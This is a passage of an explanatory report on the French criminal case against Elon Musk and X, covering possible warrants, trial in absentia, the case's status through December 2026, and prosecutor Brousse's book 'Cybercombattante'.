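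Uren saw no real chance of Musk suffering the same fate, since Durov is a French citizen and Musk is an American with his government's support. Uren also considered Telegram's record much worse, because criminal markets had flourished there while X enforced its rules, though imperfectly. He was writing two weeks before the prosecutor asked for a warrant as a fallback. If the judges issued one, Musk's American citizenship would not protect him from arrest in Paris. The cybercrime section has shown that it will use warrants, having issued them earlier in 2026 for executives of an Australian video website.

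If the case reached trial, the criminal court could try a defendant who was absent. A defendant convicted without knowing about the hearing could ask for a new trial. A fine or prison sentence would be difficult to enforce in the United States, but it could still affect the defendant's property in France and travel in Europe.

### The case since May 2026

No decision on the five suspects was public by early December 2026, seven months after the judges received the case. Neither the judges nor the prosecutor had announced a summons, a warrant or a formal investigation, and no appeal by any of the suspects was public.

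The judges had probably not placed Musk under formal investigation, because a formal investigation of the world's richest man would be hard to hide. Musk often posts about his disputes with European authorities, and the prosecutor's office has publicised most of the earlier steps itself. The judges may still have taken some steps without public notice, since judicial investigations in France are secret and judges do not have to announce that they have summoned someone.

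The main public development after May was a book by Brousse, *Cybercombattante* (Cyber Fighter), which JC Lattès was due to publish on 2 September. Noude wrote a few days before that date that the book describes her struggle with Musk and calls for him to be placed under formal investigation. Brousse also writes about the pressure that comes with such cases and says "J'ai bien plus à perdre qu'à gagner" (I have far more to lose than to gain). Her worry had some basis, since the United States had by then imposed visa restrictions on five people whom it accused of belonging to a "global censorship-industrial complex".

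Brousse is a prosecutor, and her book repeats a request that her office had already made to the judges in May, so it is not a new step in the case. The book suggests that the judges had not yet granted the request when she finished writing. It could also help the defence. When a prosecutor publicly argues for action against a named suspect, his lawyers can more easily claim that her office has a personal stake in the outcome.

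No public decision has followed the unconfirmed August reports about X's status as a host. The investigating judges have not said when they expect to finish or whether anyone has examined the version of Grok that generated the post.
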